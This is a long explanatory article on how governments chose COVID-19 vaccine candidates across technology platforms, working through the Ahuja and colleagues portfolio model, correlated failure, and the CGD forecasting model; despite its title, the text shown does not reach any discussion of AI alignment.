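# How COVID-19 vaccine candidates were chosen across technology platforms, and what this suggests for alignment research

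## Why did governments pay for several COVID-19 vaccines before knowing whether any would work?

China released the genetic sequence of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, on 11 January 2020, and the first trial of a vaccine in people began on 16 March. Americans outside trials received their first shots on 14 December. In the months between, several governments signed contracts worth billions of dollars for vaccines not yet shown to work. The United States signed its contracts through Operation Warp Speed (OWS), a programme announced on 15 May 2020 that eventually backed six vaccines. OWS had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

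Most vaccine projects fail, so governments had reason to back more than one. Each month of the pandemic also did so much damage that it seemed better to build factories before knowing which vaccines would work. But vaccines can fail for the same reason, and backing six that would fail together protects a country little better than backing one.

### From candidate to licence

A vaccine candidate is one specific vaccine under development, such as mRNA-1273, from the American company Moderna. In the preclinical stage, developers test a candidate in cells and animals for early evidence of whether it is safe and provokes a protective immune response. They then test it in people, in three phases that sometimes overlap. In Phase 1, they usually give it to fewer than 100 healthy volunteers and look for side effects as they raise the dose. Phase 2 involves a few dozen to a few hundred people and provides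 evidence on effectiveness and common short-term side effects. Phase 3 involves several hundred to many thousands of people, including some at higher risk of infection, and shows with some confidence whether the vaccine protects people.

Efficacy measures that protection as the percentage by which a vaccine lowers a person's risk. If 100 people fall ill in an unvaccinated group and 40 in a vaccinated group of the same size, the efficacy is 60%. Studies differ in which risk they count. *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) is a study for the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank in Washington. It took efficacy to mean the reduction in infections, and assumed that the same figure held for severe illness, death and passing the virus on. The trial of the vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca mainly counted people who had symptoms and a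 positive test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required an efficacy of at least 50%, so a vaccine that halved the risk could pass.

A regulator can then clear the vaccine for use in one of two ways. For full approval, the company files a licence application, and the FDA reviews the trials and the manufacturing process together. An emergency use authorisation is a temporary permission for an unlicensed product, available only during a declared emergency. The legal standard is lower, requiring only evidence that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA also asked for phase 3 data showing safety and effectiveness in a "clear and compelling manner", and it expected companies to later apply for a full licence. The distinction matters when reading forecasts from 2020, since McDonnell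 and colleagues, for instance, did not count an emergency authorisation as a success.

### Six ways to make a vaccine

A platform is a technology for making vaccines that developers can reuse by changing the target. For COVID-19, the target was usually the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. The immune system learns to recognise the spike and can then neutralise the virus.

Some platforms give the body instructions for making the spike. An mRNA vaccine carries them as a strand of genetic code inside a tiny droplet of fat, and the person's cells read the code and make the spike. A DNA vaccine carries the code as a short piece of DNA, which is hard to get into human cells, so some developers use a device that applies an electric pulse to help it enter. A viral-vector vaccine puts the code inside a different virus, often an adenovirus (a family that includes causes of the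 common cold). In most versions, this virus can no longer multiply.

Other platforms supply the viral material itself. A protein-subunit vaccine contains purified viral protein produced in cells in a factory, usually with an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. An inactivated vaccine contains whole virus killed with chemicals or heat. A live-attenuated vaccine contains a weakened virus that still multiplies in the body, which tends to produce strong and lasting immunity, but the virus could regain its strength.

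Some of these platforms were much better established than others. Protein-subunit vaccines against hepatitis B, inactivated vaccines against rabies and live-attenuated vaccines against measles had been in use for years. As of October 2020, regulators had not licensed any mRNA or DNA vaccine against an infectious disease in people, and no country had used a non-replicating viral vector for mass immunisation. The newer methods had the advantage of speed. Manufacturers can make mRNA vaccines without growing the dangerous virus, but to make inactivated vaccines they have to grow it in bulk in high-containment plants, which are scarce.

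Vaccines on the same platform share methods and problems as well as a basic idea. Makers of protein-subunit vaccines typically grow their protein in insect cells and purify it by the same filtering steps. The early mRNA candidates needed deep-frozen storage, and their makers all had to find a fat droplet that people could tolerate, since some kinds are toxic at high doses. Viral-vector vaccines raised the worry that many people already had antibodies to the carrier virus, which would weaken the vaccine's effect. The overlap saves time, and some OWS companies used data from earlier vaccines on the same platform instead of starting afresh. It also means that a problem with one candidate may affect others on its platform.

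Vaccines on the same platform share only some of their risks. GAO describes platforms as having fairly uniform and predictable characteristics, including side effects, while the immune response differs with each antigen, the molecule that the immune system learns to recognise. Two mRNA vaccines could share a storage problem and still differ in dose, in the droplet that carries the mRNA, or in the exact form of the spike. In early 2020 there was little evidence on how often vaccines on the same platform fail together.

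### What the record suggested

Planners had figures for the chance that a single candidate would succeed. McDonnell and colleagues put the historical rate at 8.8% for simple vaccines and 2.4% for complex ones, from the start of preclinical work to a successful phase 3 trial. A vaccine counts as simple if developers have already used its platform for other vaccines, and as complex if it takes a completely novel approach with no existing platform. The underlying numbers came from *Funding global health product R&D* (Terry, Yamey and colleagues, 2018), which presents a costing tool for research on diseases of the poor.

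The rates are products of four steps, and the steps show where projects die:

| Stage | Simple vaccine | Complex vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| Phase 1 | 68.4% | 50.0% |
| Phase 2 | 45.9% | 21.6% |
| Phase 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| All four | 9.1% | 2.8% |

The bottom row is the product of the rows above it. It differs a little from the CGD figures because McDonnell and colleagues rounded each step before multiplying. Simple and complex vaccines succeed at the same rate in the laboratory and at similar rates in phase 3. Most of the difference between them comes from phase 2, which about one in five complex vaccines passes. By the same estimates, the full development process takes about nine and a half years for a simple vaccine and twelve and a half for a complex one.

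Pronker, Weenen and colleagues (2013) found similarly low odds in *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified*. They followed vaccine projects from 1998 to 2009 and found that a project at the preclinical stage had a 6% chance of reaching the market, after 10.7 years on average. *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of mRNA vaccines, cites a higher figure from Wong and colleagues, who found that 33.4% of vaccine candidates for infectious diseases were approved. Part of the difference is that Wong's team counted from phase 1, which leaves out candidates that had already failed in animals. But even counted from phase 1, the projects that Pronker and colleagues followed had only a 17% chance of reaching the market, while the simple vaccines in the table succeed 22% of the time and the complex ones 7%.

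This seems to have fit COVID-19 only loosely, for reasons that point in opposite directions.

No developer had ever brought a human coronavirus vaccine to market, which was a reason for pessimism. But the historical failure counts include projects that companies dropped for any reason, including lack of money. The SARS and Zika epidemics ended before anyone had finished a vaccine, and US agencies moved the funds elsewhere. A candidate with government backing was unlikely to lose its funding this way. The figures also did not distinguish well between platforms. Terry and colleagues define "simple" by platform but sorted the vaccines in their data by disease, and McDonnell and colleagues knew of no good source for success rates by platform.

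### Paying for the factory first

Companies normally develop vaccines one stage at a time, because each stage is expensive, especially the later ones, and the results of each help them judge whether the next is likely to succeed. Terry and colleagues estimate that phase 3 for a simple vaccine costs about $111 million, compared with $22 million for everything before it. The company must also pay for a factory. A plant that supplies early trials makes thousands or tens of thousands of doses, and scaling up to millions usually takes several years of process development, construction and inspection. A company that builds before it has phase 3 results may end up with a plant for a vaccine it can't sell.

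At-risk investment means spending that manufacturing money before trials show whether the vaccine works. "Risk" here means financial risk. The vaccines are still tested in volunteers, and all six OWS companies collected early safety and antibody data from small groups before they began large studies. Construction happens during testing instead of after it, so that doses are ready, or nearly ready, when the regulator decides.

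The case for paying for vaccines before knowing whether they work is that a pandemic's losses are much larger than the price of manufacturing capacity. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) estimates that, as of January 2021, COVID-19 was killing 300,000 people a month and reducing world output by about $500 billion a month. *Expanding capacity for vaccines* (2022) adds lost schooling and worse mental health, which those figures leave out. Manufacturing capacity for one vaccine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Developing Covid-19 Vaccines at Pandemic Speed* (2020), an article from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccine development. The world was losing nearly $700 million of output an hour, which is roughly the price of that capacity.

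Suppose that $1 billion spent early has a one in ten chance of ending the pandemic a month sooner. The expected gain in output alone is $50 billion. This estimate is rough, because one plant supplies only part of the world and would rarely end the pandemic a whole month sooner. But the expected gain is fifty times the spending, so the spending would be worthwhile even if the estimate were much too high.

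Bill Gates made the case for paying early on American television in April 2020. He planned to fund factories for seven vaccine candidates, though he expected to use two at most (Hamilton, 2020, *Bill Gates is funding new factories for potential coronavirus vaccines*). He accepted that this would waste a few billion dollars because the economy was losing trillions.

Companies that built capacity on their own would have borne the loss if a vaccine failed and collected only a small share of the benefit if it worked. Ahuja and colleagues cite an estimate that raising world capacity in January 2021 from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year was worth $1.75 trillion to society. At $15 a dose, manufacturers' extra revenue came to about $30 billion. A firm that considers only its own revenue and risk will build less, and later, than the public would want, so these economists wanted buyers to pay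 for capacity directly and carry most of the risk of failure. Some firms did build at their own risk, including Pfizer, but Pfizer did not build enough to serve the world in 2021.

### Why six vaccines may be worth less than six chances

None of this settles how many candidates to back. A factory for a second vaccine adds doses if both vaccines work. Its value as insurance depends on how likely the second vaccine is to work if the first fails.

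If a government buys six vaccine candidates, each with an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that all six fail is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. That leaves about an 88% chance of at least one working vaccine. If the six instead depend on the same thing, so that they all succeed or all fail, the chance of at least one success drops to 30%, the same as for a single candidate. The average number of successes is 1.8 in both cases, so a planner who looked only at averages would miss the difference.

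In reality, the candidates' outcomes are partly linked. If the six candidates form three pairs, each on a different platform, and both candidates in a pair always succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus 0.7 cubed, or 66%. OWS ended up with two candidates on each of three platforms, though nobody thought that the outcomes within each pair would match perfectly.

A problem common to all the vaccines limits the chance of success, however many candidates there are. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an obstacle that defeats every vaccine, and that otherwise the candidates succeed or fail independently, with each still having a 30% chance of success overall. Six candidates then give a 75% chance of at least one success, and adding more can never raise it above 80%. Buying more vaccines helps against failures specific to one candidate, and spreading the money over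 platforms helps against failures specific to one platform, but neither helps against an obstacle that all of them share. Ahuja and colleagues built a model for vaccine buyers that separates failures into layers of this kind.

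## How does the main economists' model treat vaccines that fail together, and how many does it say to buy?

Ahuja and colleagues, including the economists Susan Athey, Michael Kremer and Alex Tabarrok, built their model to advise a government on how many vaccine candidates to pay for before approval and how much factory capacity to buy from each. They revised it throughout 2020 as trials progressed. The version they describe in most detail uses their August assumptions, and its best portfolio for the United States contains 27 candidates, compared with the six that OWS backed. They intended such figures to guide the size and spread of a portfolio, since choosing particular vaccines would require a close look at each one.

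### Four hurdles for each candidate

In the nested model, a candidate fails if there is a problem at any of four levels. The first level is COVID-19 vaccines in general, since some property of the virus might prevent any of them from working. The second is the candidate's platform, and the third is its subcategory, a narrower group within the platform. Moderna's vaccine, for example, belongs to the RNA platform and to the subcategory of mRNA wrapped in fat droplets. The fourth level is the candidate itself.

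Each condition has its own probability, written q, and the candidate's chance of success is the product of the four:

P(success) = q(overall) × q(platform) × q(subcategory) × q(candidate)

Candidates' results are linked through the conditions they share. A simulation in the economists' published code, in the file *R/distributions.R*, draws one random result for the whole field, one for each platform, one for each subcategory and one for each candidate. If the draw for the RNA platform is a failure, every RNA vaccine fails in that run, regardless of its own draw.

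For August 2020, Ahuja and colleagues set q(overall) at 0.9 and q(subcategory) at 0.8. They gave viral-vector, inactivated, live-attenuated and protein-subunit vaccines a platform value of 0.8, on the grounds that developers had used these technologies extensively. RNA got 0.6 and DNA 0.4. The candidate's own value depended on how far it had progressed: 0.5 in phase 3, 0.32 in phase 2, 0.23 in phase 1 and 0.14 before human trials. Multiplying the four gives these chances of success:

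| Platform | Preclinical | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established (0.8) | 8% | 13% | 18% | 29% |
| RNA (0.6) | 6% | 10% | 14% | 22% |
| DNA (0.4) | 4% | 7% | 9% | 14% |

The grouping rates non-replicating viral vectors too favourably, given that they were still new to mass immunisation. But the figures in the phase 3 column look too low. The highest is 29%, whereas historically about 71% of simple vaccines that entered phase 3 passed it.

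Much of the gap comes from the definition of success. A candidate succeeds only if it passes its trials, wins approval, and is produced in substantial quantities within a short time. Fast production is hard because regulators approve each factory separately, and a change of supplier can mean certifying the process again. Pfizer, for example, first projected 40 million doses for 2020 and delivered half of that.

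The rest of the gap arises because the model raises only a candidate's own value as the candidate advances, and keeps the values for the shared hurdles fixed. An RNA vaccine in phase 3 has already produced antibodies in volunteers, which is some evidence that the RNA platform works, but q(platform) stays at 0.6 for that vaccine and for every other RNA vaccine.

The code also allows a fifth condition, covering the part of the virus that a vaccine targets. In the settings file, *R/Parameters.R*, the default chance that the target causes no problem is 1 for the spike protein, so this condition has no effect on the results. The other probabilities in the file match the August ones.

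### What a shared platform does to the odds

Two viral-vector vaccines in phase 3 that belong to the same subcategory share the first three hurdles, and the chance of clearing all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.576. If they do, each vaccine has an independent 50% chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 75%. The overall chance of at least one success is therefore 0.576 × 0.75, or 43%.

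If we replace one of them with a protein-subunit vaccine in phase 3, the two share only the overall hurdle. If they clear it, each succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.32, and both fail with probability 0.68², or about 0.46. The chance of at least one success is 0.9 × 0.54, or about 48%. Neither vaccine is more likely to succeed on its own than before, so the five-point gain comes only from having fewer problems in common.

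The same method gives the strength of the link between any two candidates. A correlation of 0 means that one outcome tells you nothing about the other, and a correlation of 1 means that both always succeed or fail together. For two phase 3 vaccines on established platforms:

| The two candidates share | At least one succeeds | Correlation | Second's chance if the first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcategory and platform | 43% | 0.30 | 20% |
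| Platform only | 46% | 0.16 | 24% |
| Neither | 48% | 0.04 | 28% |
| Nothing at all (independent) | 49% | 0 | 29% |

Ahuja and colleagues describe the correlation they assumed as "modest", and these figures support that description. When a viral-vector vaccine fails, its closest relative still has a 20% chance of success, compared with 29% before the failure, so its value as insurance falls by about a third.

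The losses add up in a larger portfolio. Suppose a government backs six candidates in phase 3, two each of RNA, viral-vector and protein-subunit vaccines, with each pair in one subcategory. This resembles the portfolio that OWS ended up with, although its vaccines were not all so far along in August. Leaving aside the overall hurdle, the vector pair produces at least one success with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.48. The protein pair has the same chance, and the RNA pair has 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.36. All three pairs fail with probability 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.64, or about 0.17, so at least one vaccine succeeds with probability 0.83. Multiplying this by the 0.9 chance of clearing the overall hurdle gives 74%.

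A planner who used the same six success rates but treated the outcomes as independent would put the chance of at least one success at 84%. That planner would estimate a 16% chance that every candidate fails, when the chance is really 26%.

Ten of those 26 points come from the overall hurdle, which keeps the chance of at least one success below 90% for a portfolio of any size. The limit is lower for a narrow portfolio. Six phase 3 vector vaccines in one subcategory give a 57% chance of at least one success, and a hundred would give less than 58%. If the vector vaccines came from many subcategories, the limit would be 72%. Six phase 3 vaccines from six different platforms would give 78%, which is better than the three pairs, even though one of the six would be a DNA vaccine and DNA is the weakest platform in the model.

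This is why the model's best portfolio includes some candidates with poor odds. Suppose a government already has two phase 3 vector vaccines from one subcategory, which give it a 43% chance of at least one success. A third from the same subcategory adds about 7 percentage points. A phase 3 RNA vaccine adds 11 points, although its own chance of success is lower (22% against 29%). Even a phase 2 protein-subunit vaccine, with an 18% chance of success, adds nearly 10 points. In the published version of their appendix, Ahuja and colleagues rank the candidates by how much each adds to the chance of at least one success.

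### From working vaccines to money

The number of doses also matters, not just whether at least one vaccine succeeds. The model measures it by effective capacity, the courses per month that come from successful candidates. (A course is all the doses one person needs.) If the government buys capacity v from each candidate, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, effective capacity is the sum of y × v over all the candidates. The government learns this total only after the trials, when it has already signed the contracts.

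The model values that capacity by comparing two vaccination schedules, one with early investment and one without. In the baseline case, early investment lets vaccination start three months sooner, at whatever rate the effective capacity allows. After those three months, both schedules run at the same rate, which the published code calculates by dividing a world capacity of 500 million courses a month by population. The benefit of investing early is the harm avoided because more people have been vaccinated at each point in time.

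The harm has an economic part and a health part. Ahuja and colleagues based the economic part on World Bank estimates of losses between 5% and 20% of GDP. For the health part, they assumed 200,000 deaths a month worldwide, spread in proportion to population. They valued an American life at $7 million, and lives elsewhere in proportion to the country's GDP per person. They assumed that a person who dies of COVID-19 loses ten years out of a life expectancy of 71, so they counted each death as 10/71 of the value of a life, or just under $1 million for an American.

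On these numbers, the United States has about 8,500 deaths a month, worth $8 billion. Its economic loss is far larger, about $118 billion a month under the default settings in *R/Parameters.R*, assuming the country loses the same share of output as the rest of the world. Most of the benefit in the results therefore comes from protecting GDP, which matters when comparing rich and poor countries.

The economists halved the total harm to allow for better treatments and other ways of controlling the disease. They later judged this too optimistic, because infections were at a record high when the first vaccines arrived, so they think the model understates the benefits of investing early.

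Vaccinating the first people does the most good. The economists assumed that protecting a high-priority person, such as an elderly person or a health worker, averts five to ten times as much of the mortality-related harm as protecting anyone else, with higher values for richer countries. The benefit per person falls by half once 40% of the population has been vaccinated, and it falls to zero at 70%, where they assumed all harm stops. They did not know whether the economy would recover in line with deaths or with infections, so they averaged this curve with a straight line.

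For a country where 15% of people are high-priority and each counts six times as much as anyone else, vaccinating the first 15% of the population removes, on average, about 45% of the harm. Going from 15% to 40% removes another 28%, and going from 40% to 70% removes the last 27%.

In the model's baseline, the government pays $10 for the capacity to make one course per year, so capacity for one course a month costs $120. The economists checked this against the US contract that paid AstraZeneca $1.2 billion for 300 million doses. They calculated that the contract implied a cost of about $6 for the same yearly capacity. Since they regarded AstraZeneca's vaccine as one of the cheapest to make, they thought the cost for others would be between $4 and $20.

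The government then picks the amounts that maximise expected benefits minus cost. For any portfolio, the code calculates the probability of each possible level of effective capacity, values each level, averages those values weighted by probability, and subtracts the price. To find the best portfolio, it adds or removes a block of capacity for one candidate at a time, keeping any change that improves the result, until no single change does. According to the documentation for this function, *portfolioPriceTaker* (2020), the blocks start at 10 million courses a month, then shrink to 1 million and finally to 100,000.

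The package includes a tutorial, *Finding the optimal portfolio for a country*, that runs the search for Peru. With the largest blocks, the best portfolio it found was worth $1.46 billion after costs. Blocks of 1 million courses raised this to $3.02 billion, and the smallest blocks added only about $10 million more. The final portfolio gives Peru capacity for 17 million courses a month, costs $2.04 billion and has expected benefits of $5.07 billion. Large blocks work poorly for a country of 32 million people because they force it to put too much money into too few candidates.

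In the model, a country does best to spread its purchases over many candidates because each extra course from the same vaccine is worth less than the one before. The extra capacity is useless if that vaccine fails and adds little if it succeeds, since the country already has plenty of doses. Capacity for another candidate can produce doses when the first has failed, which is when the country needs them most.

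### Twenty-seven candidates, or eighteen

The number of candidates in the best portfolio depends on the country and on the assumptions:

| Scenario | United States | United Kingdom | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ($10, three months sooner) | 27 | 21 | 12 |
| Half the baseline budget | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| Price of $4 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Price of $20 | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Vaccines six months sooner | 30 | 30 | 18 |
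| Higher chance of success for all | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Higher chance of success for RNA only | 24 | 21 | 11 |

In the baseline, the United States buys capacity for 462 million courses a month, more than one for every resident. It buys this much because, on average, only 98 million of those courses, or 21%, come from candidates that succeed. The capacity costs $170 per person, or about $55 billion, and the expected benefits are $923 per person, or about $300 billion.

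In the model, Chile buys from fewer candidates and gets less than half as much capacity per person, mainly because it has less output to lose. Its expected benefits are $183 per person. The average low-income country buys from one or two candidates, with only enough capacity for about two courses a month per thousand people. These portfolios maximise each country's own benefits in dollars and would not save the most lives worldwide.

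Most of the benefit comes from the first half of the spending. If the United States spends half as much, it buys from 18 candidates instead of 27 and still gets $775 of the $923 in benefits per person, or 84%. The first half of the budget returns about $9 for every dollar, and the second half returns about $1.75. If the model is right, buying from 27 candidates is still the better choice, but the case for the last nine is much weaker than for the first few, and a modest error in the assumptions could overturn it.

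Raising the price from $10 to $20 has a similar effect. The US portfolio falls from 27 candidates to 18, and its capacity from 462 million courses a month to 304 million. The higher price may well be more realistic, because the baseline assumes that a country can buy as much as it wants at $10 without affecting the market. That may be true of Chile, but it is less plausible if every country follows the same advice.

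Ahuja and colleagues estimated what would happen in that case. They assumed that manufacturers could supply up to 200 million doses a month at constant cost, and that beyond this point a 1% increase in supply would require a 3% increase in price. Supply and demand then balanced at a price of around $40, which many poor countries could not afford. If supply were twice as responsive to price, the price would be about $20. The economists used the portfolios they recommended at $20 when they compared their advice with what governments had bought, and the portfolio for the United States in that comparison had 18 candidates.

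In the model, better odds of success lead some countries to buy less and others to buy more. Ahuja and colleagues ran a version in which every candidate is half as likely to fail for reasons of its own, so that a phase 3 candidate's chance of avoiding such a failure rises from 0.5 to 0.75. US capacity fell from 462 million courses a month to 337 million, because the country needed to buy less to end up with enough. Middle-income countries bought more, since each dollar now yielded more working capacity. A country would buy nothing if success were impossible, and at most enough to vaccinate everyone in the first month if success were certain, but it can buy more than that when the odds are in between.

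The economists write that all countries should buy from more candidates in this version, but in their table the number for the United States falls from 27 to 25. The number rises from 21 to 25 for the United Kingdom and from 12 to 24 for Chile.

Raising only the RNA platform's value, from 0.6 to 0.8, changes little. The US portfolio shrinks to 24 candidates, and the expected benefits rise by less than 2%. The portfolio was already broad enough that it depended little on whether the economists had been too pessimistic about RNA.

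Where the table shows 30, the true optimum may be higher. The setting "Number of candidates to consider" in *R/Parameters.R* defaults to 30, and no country in the published results exceeds that number.

### A test of correlation that also changes the odds

Ahuja and colleagues tested how many candidates countries would buy if vaccines were more likely to fail together. They doubled the chance of a problem at the subcategory level and halved the chance of a problem with the candidate itself, to keep each candidate's total chance of success the same. The US portfolio grew from 27 candidates to 30, the British one from 21 to 27 and the Chilean one from 12 to 23. The economists concluded that countries buy from more candidates to diversify.

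But the two changes do not cancel out. Doubling the chance of a subcategory problem from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers q(subcategory) from 0.8 to 0.6. Halving a phase 3 candidate's own chance of failure, from 0.5 to 0.25, raises q(candidate) to 0.75. The product of the two rises from 0.40 to 0.45. For preclinical candidates, the change is much larger:

| Stage | q(subcategory) × q(candidate), baseline | After the stated change | q(candidate) that would keep the product constant |
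|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Phase 2 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Phase 1 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Preclinical | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Including the overall and platform hurdles, the chance of success for a preclinical vaccine on an established platform rises from 8% to 25%. With a 25% chance, a government would want to buy many more early-stage candidates, regardless of any change in the correlation.

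The results suggest that the economists did not keep each candidate's chance of success the same when they added correlation, though it is possible that they did and only described the change loosely. In the baseline, 21% of the capacity that the United States buys is expected to succeed, and this rises to 27% in the correlation run. If each candidate's chance had stayed the same, even a portfolio made up only of phase 3 vaccines on established platforms would reach 29%. A portfolio of 30 candidates would have to consist almost entirely of such vaccines to average 27%.

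Comparing the correlation run with the run in which all candidates have better odds shows this more precisely. Both runs halve each candidate's own chance of failure. On a literal reading, they differ only in q(subcategory), which is 0.6 in the correlation run and 0.8 in the other. The share of capacity that succeeds should therefore be about three quarters as high in the correlation run, allowing for some difference in what the countries buy. For the United States, the shares are 27% and 37%, a ratio of 0.72. For the world, the ratio is 0.73.

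The published US benefits also move in the wrong direction, rising from $923 to $984 per person as correlation increases, while the cost falls from $170 to $149. If the odds of success are unchanged, more correlation makes effective capacity less predictable without raising its average. Each extra course is worth less than the one before, so a country loses more from a shortage than it gains from an equal surplus. More correlation therefore cannot make any portfolio worth more, so the value of the best portfolio cannot rise either.

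The published code does not resolve this. The subcategory and candidate probabilities are separate settings, and nothing in *R/Parameters.R* adjusts one when a user changes the other. No script in the package's file list, *Files in jc-castillo/vaccineEarlyInvest* (2020), has a name that suggests this run. The published appendix describes the change in the same way as the working paper.

So the run raises both the correlation and the odds of success, and either could explain the larger portfolios. A test that separates the two would use the values in the last column of the table. With those values, the correlation between two phase 3 vector vaccines in the same subcategory rises from 0.30 to 0.53, and the chance that at least one of them works falls from 43% to 38%. For the six-vaccine portfolio, the chance that at least one works falls from 74% to 70%.

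If correlation were higher, the best number of candidates could rise or fall. A country would have reason to drop a second vaccine from the same subcategory, because it would be worth less as insurance, but might add several from other subcategories, which would be worth more by comparison. Higher correlation favours spreading purchases across technologies, but the published run doesn't show that it favours buying from more candidates.

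### What the model assumes away

In the model, a government makes all its purchases at once, before learning which vaccines work. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a richer model could let buyers learn from earlier vaccines before investing in later ones. This could help a lot when candidates tend to succeed or fail together. If a phase 3 vector vaccine succeeds, the chance that another in its subcategory will succeed rises from 29% to 50%, and if it fails, the chance falls to 20%. A government that waited for the first result could then invest more or less in that subcategory, but it would lose months.

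For the same reason, the model doesn't give candidates separate delivery dates, so a preclinical candidate that succeeds supplies doses from the same day as one already in phase 3. The low probabilities of success for early-stage candidates partly make up for this, because success requires reaching scale quickly. Even so, a government in August 2020 could have put off buying many of the early-stage candidates until it had results from the leading candidates, and the model's figure of 27 does not account for that option.

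The model also simplifies by using a single price for every candidate's capacity, whether it is an RNA vaccine that needs new factories or a protein vaccine made with familiar equipment. The cost function in *R/distributions.R* only multiplies this price by the total capacity, so adding a candidate has no fixed cost, such as a large trial or the time of the officials who manage the contract. The search can give a candidate as little as 100,000 courses a month and still count it towards the number of candidates bought. A realistic fixed cost for each candidate would probably eliminate some of the smallest purchases and bring the best number for the United States below 27.

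The model also leaves out the reuse of factories, which favours spreading purchases across platforms. If one RNA vaccine fails and another succeeds, the factory for the first might be able to make the second. *R/Parameters.R* has settings for the share of capacity cost that a buyer could reuse within a platform or subcategory, but their defaults are zero. Allowing for reuse would make buying several vaccines on one platform more attractive and offset some of the loss from their failing together.

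The probabilities are the least certain part of the model. Ahuja and colleagues drew on historical data and conversations with experts, but the values are their own judgements, especially the split between the four levels. Past success rates help to estimate the product of the four probabilities, but they are much less useful for separating platform risk from candidate risk, and the value of diversification depends on that split. Lowering the probability at the overall level from 0.9 to 0.8 would also reduce the six-vaccine portfolio's chance of at least one success from 74% to 66%.

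In early 2021, after several vaccines had worked, including those based on mRNA, Ahuja and colleagues offered three possible explanations: the world was lucky, they had underestimated the chance of success, or they had underestimated the correlation. The last two are hard to tell apart because either could make two vaccines more likely to both succeed. Under the August values, two phase 3 RNA vaccines in the same subcategory both succeed 11% of the time. Raising the RNA platform's value from 0.6 to 0.8 increases this to 14.4%. So does increasing the correlation while keeping each vaccine's odds the same, as in the clean test above.

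## What did other models and forecasters assume about shared failure?

The nested model requires a probability for each obstacle that vaccines might share, and Ahuja and colleagues had to estimate most of these by judgement. Among other 2020 forecasts of the same vaccines, the CGD model adjusts a vaccine's odds of success whenever another vaccine on its platform passes or fails a trial, while an early simulation treated every candidate's outcome as independent. CEPI also assumed independence when it chose platforms to fund in 2018, and it diversified because its advisers said they preferred variety.

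### How the CGD model works

McDonnell and colleagues simulated the 235 COVID-19 vaccines in development in September 2020. They contacted 80 vaccine experts, and 16 agreed to an interview. Eight came from industry, four from universities and four from public bodies. Three of the 16 were working on a leading COVID-19 vaccine. The first eight mostly rated each platform from 1 to 10, and the modellers converted the ratings into probabilities. They showed the other eight the mean and range of the answers so far. That probably made the later answers more consistent, but it also makes agreement among the 16 weaker evidence than if they had all answered independently.

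On average, the experts gave a well-funded vaccine a 46% chance of passing phase 3, well below the historical rate of 60% to 70%. They expected regulators to let candidates through the early phases with little scrutiny because the need was urgent, so flaws would only appear in phase 3. The model's inputs for the chance of passing phase 3 are 65% for protein-subunit vaccines, 50% for viral vectors, 47% for RNA and 26% for DNA.

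The program then simulates one month at a time. When a vaccine reaches the end of a phase, a random draw determines whether it passes. Each run produces one possible future. The modellers ran 30,000 of them and counted how often each outcome occurred, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

Vaccines on the same platform affect each other through one formula, which the program applies after each result in phase 1, 2 or 3:

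P′ = P + C × (A − P)

P is the chance of passing that phase, estimated before any results are in. A is the share of the platform's vaccines that have passed it so far, and C is the strength of the link. The program uses only P if C is 0 and only A if C is 100%.

For viral vectors that can't multiply, P in phase 3 and C are both 50%. If the first such vaccine passes, A is 1, and the chance for the next one rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 75%. If the first one fails, the chance falls to 25%, and after one pass and one failure it is back at 50%. For mRNA, C is only 12.5%, so a first success raises the chance from 47% to 54% and a first failure lowers it to 41%.

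For the first two vaccines on a platform to report at a given phase, C equals the correlation between their results. The formula gives a short record as much weight as a long one, so ten passes out of ten raise a viral vector's chance of success to 75%, the same as one out of one. McDonnell and colleagues call the method "a Bayesian type approach", though a full Bayesian calculation would shift the estimate further as evidence accumulated.

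The program also carries each change over to the other phases. According to the Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions Methodology*, it divides the new chance of success by the old one, then multiplies the chance at every phase by that ratio, up to 100%, for every vaccine on the platform. As a side effect, one vaccine's result can greatly change another's chance of approval. A well-funded viral-vector vaccine still in preclinical work starts with about a 13% chance of approval. If another viral-vector vaccine passes phase 3, the ratio is 1.5, the chance of passing nearly all the other phases rises to 100%, and the chance of approval rises to 74%. If the other vaccine fails, the chance of passing each phase halves and the chance of approval falls to 0.4%.

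Those two results are equally likely, so the average chance after the result is 37%, almost three times what it was before. A sound forecast shouldn't rise on average just because a result is due. The rule therefore inflates the chances of early candidates on strongly linked platforms, as well as linking those chances. The distortion is much smaller for vaccines already in phase 3, whose average chance rises from 37% to 42%.

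### Where the correlation ratings came from

The interviewers asked whether one scientific success or failure would change the odds for other vaccines on the platform. Many of the experts struggled with the question or had views on only a few platforms:

| Platform | Said high | Said medium | Said low | Rating used | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-replicating adenoviral vector | 5 | 0 | 0 | High | 50% |
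| Replicating adenoviral vector | 1 | 0 | 0 | High | 50% |
| Protein subunit | 1 | 1 | 1 | Medium | 25% |
| Inactivated | 0 | 2 | 1 | Medium | 25% |
| Live attenuated | 1 | 1 | 1 | Medium | 25% |
| DNA | 1 | 0 | 0 | Medium | 25% |
| mRNA | 2 | 1 | 4 | Low | 12.5% |

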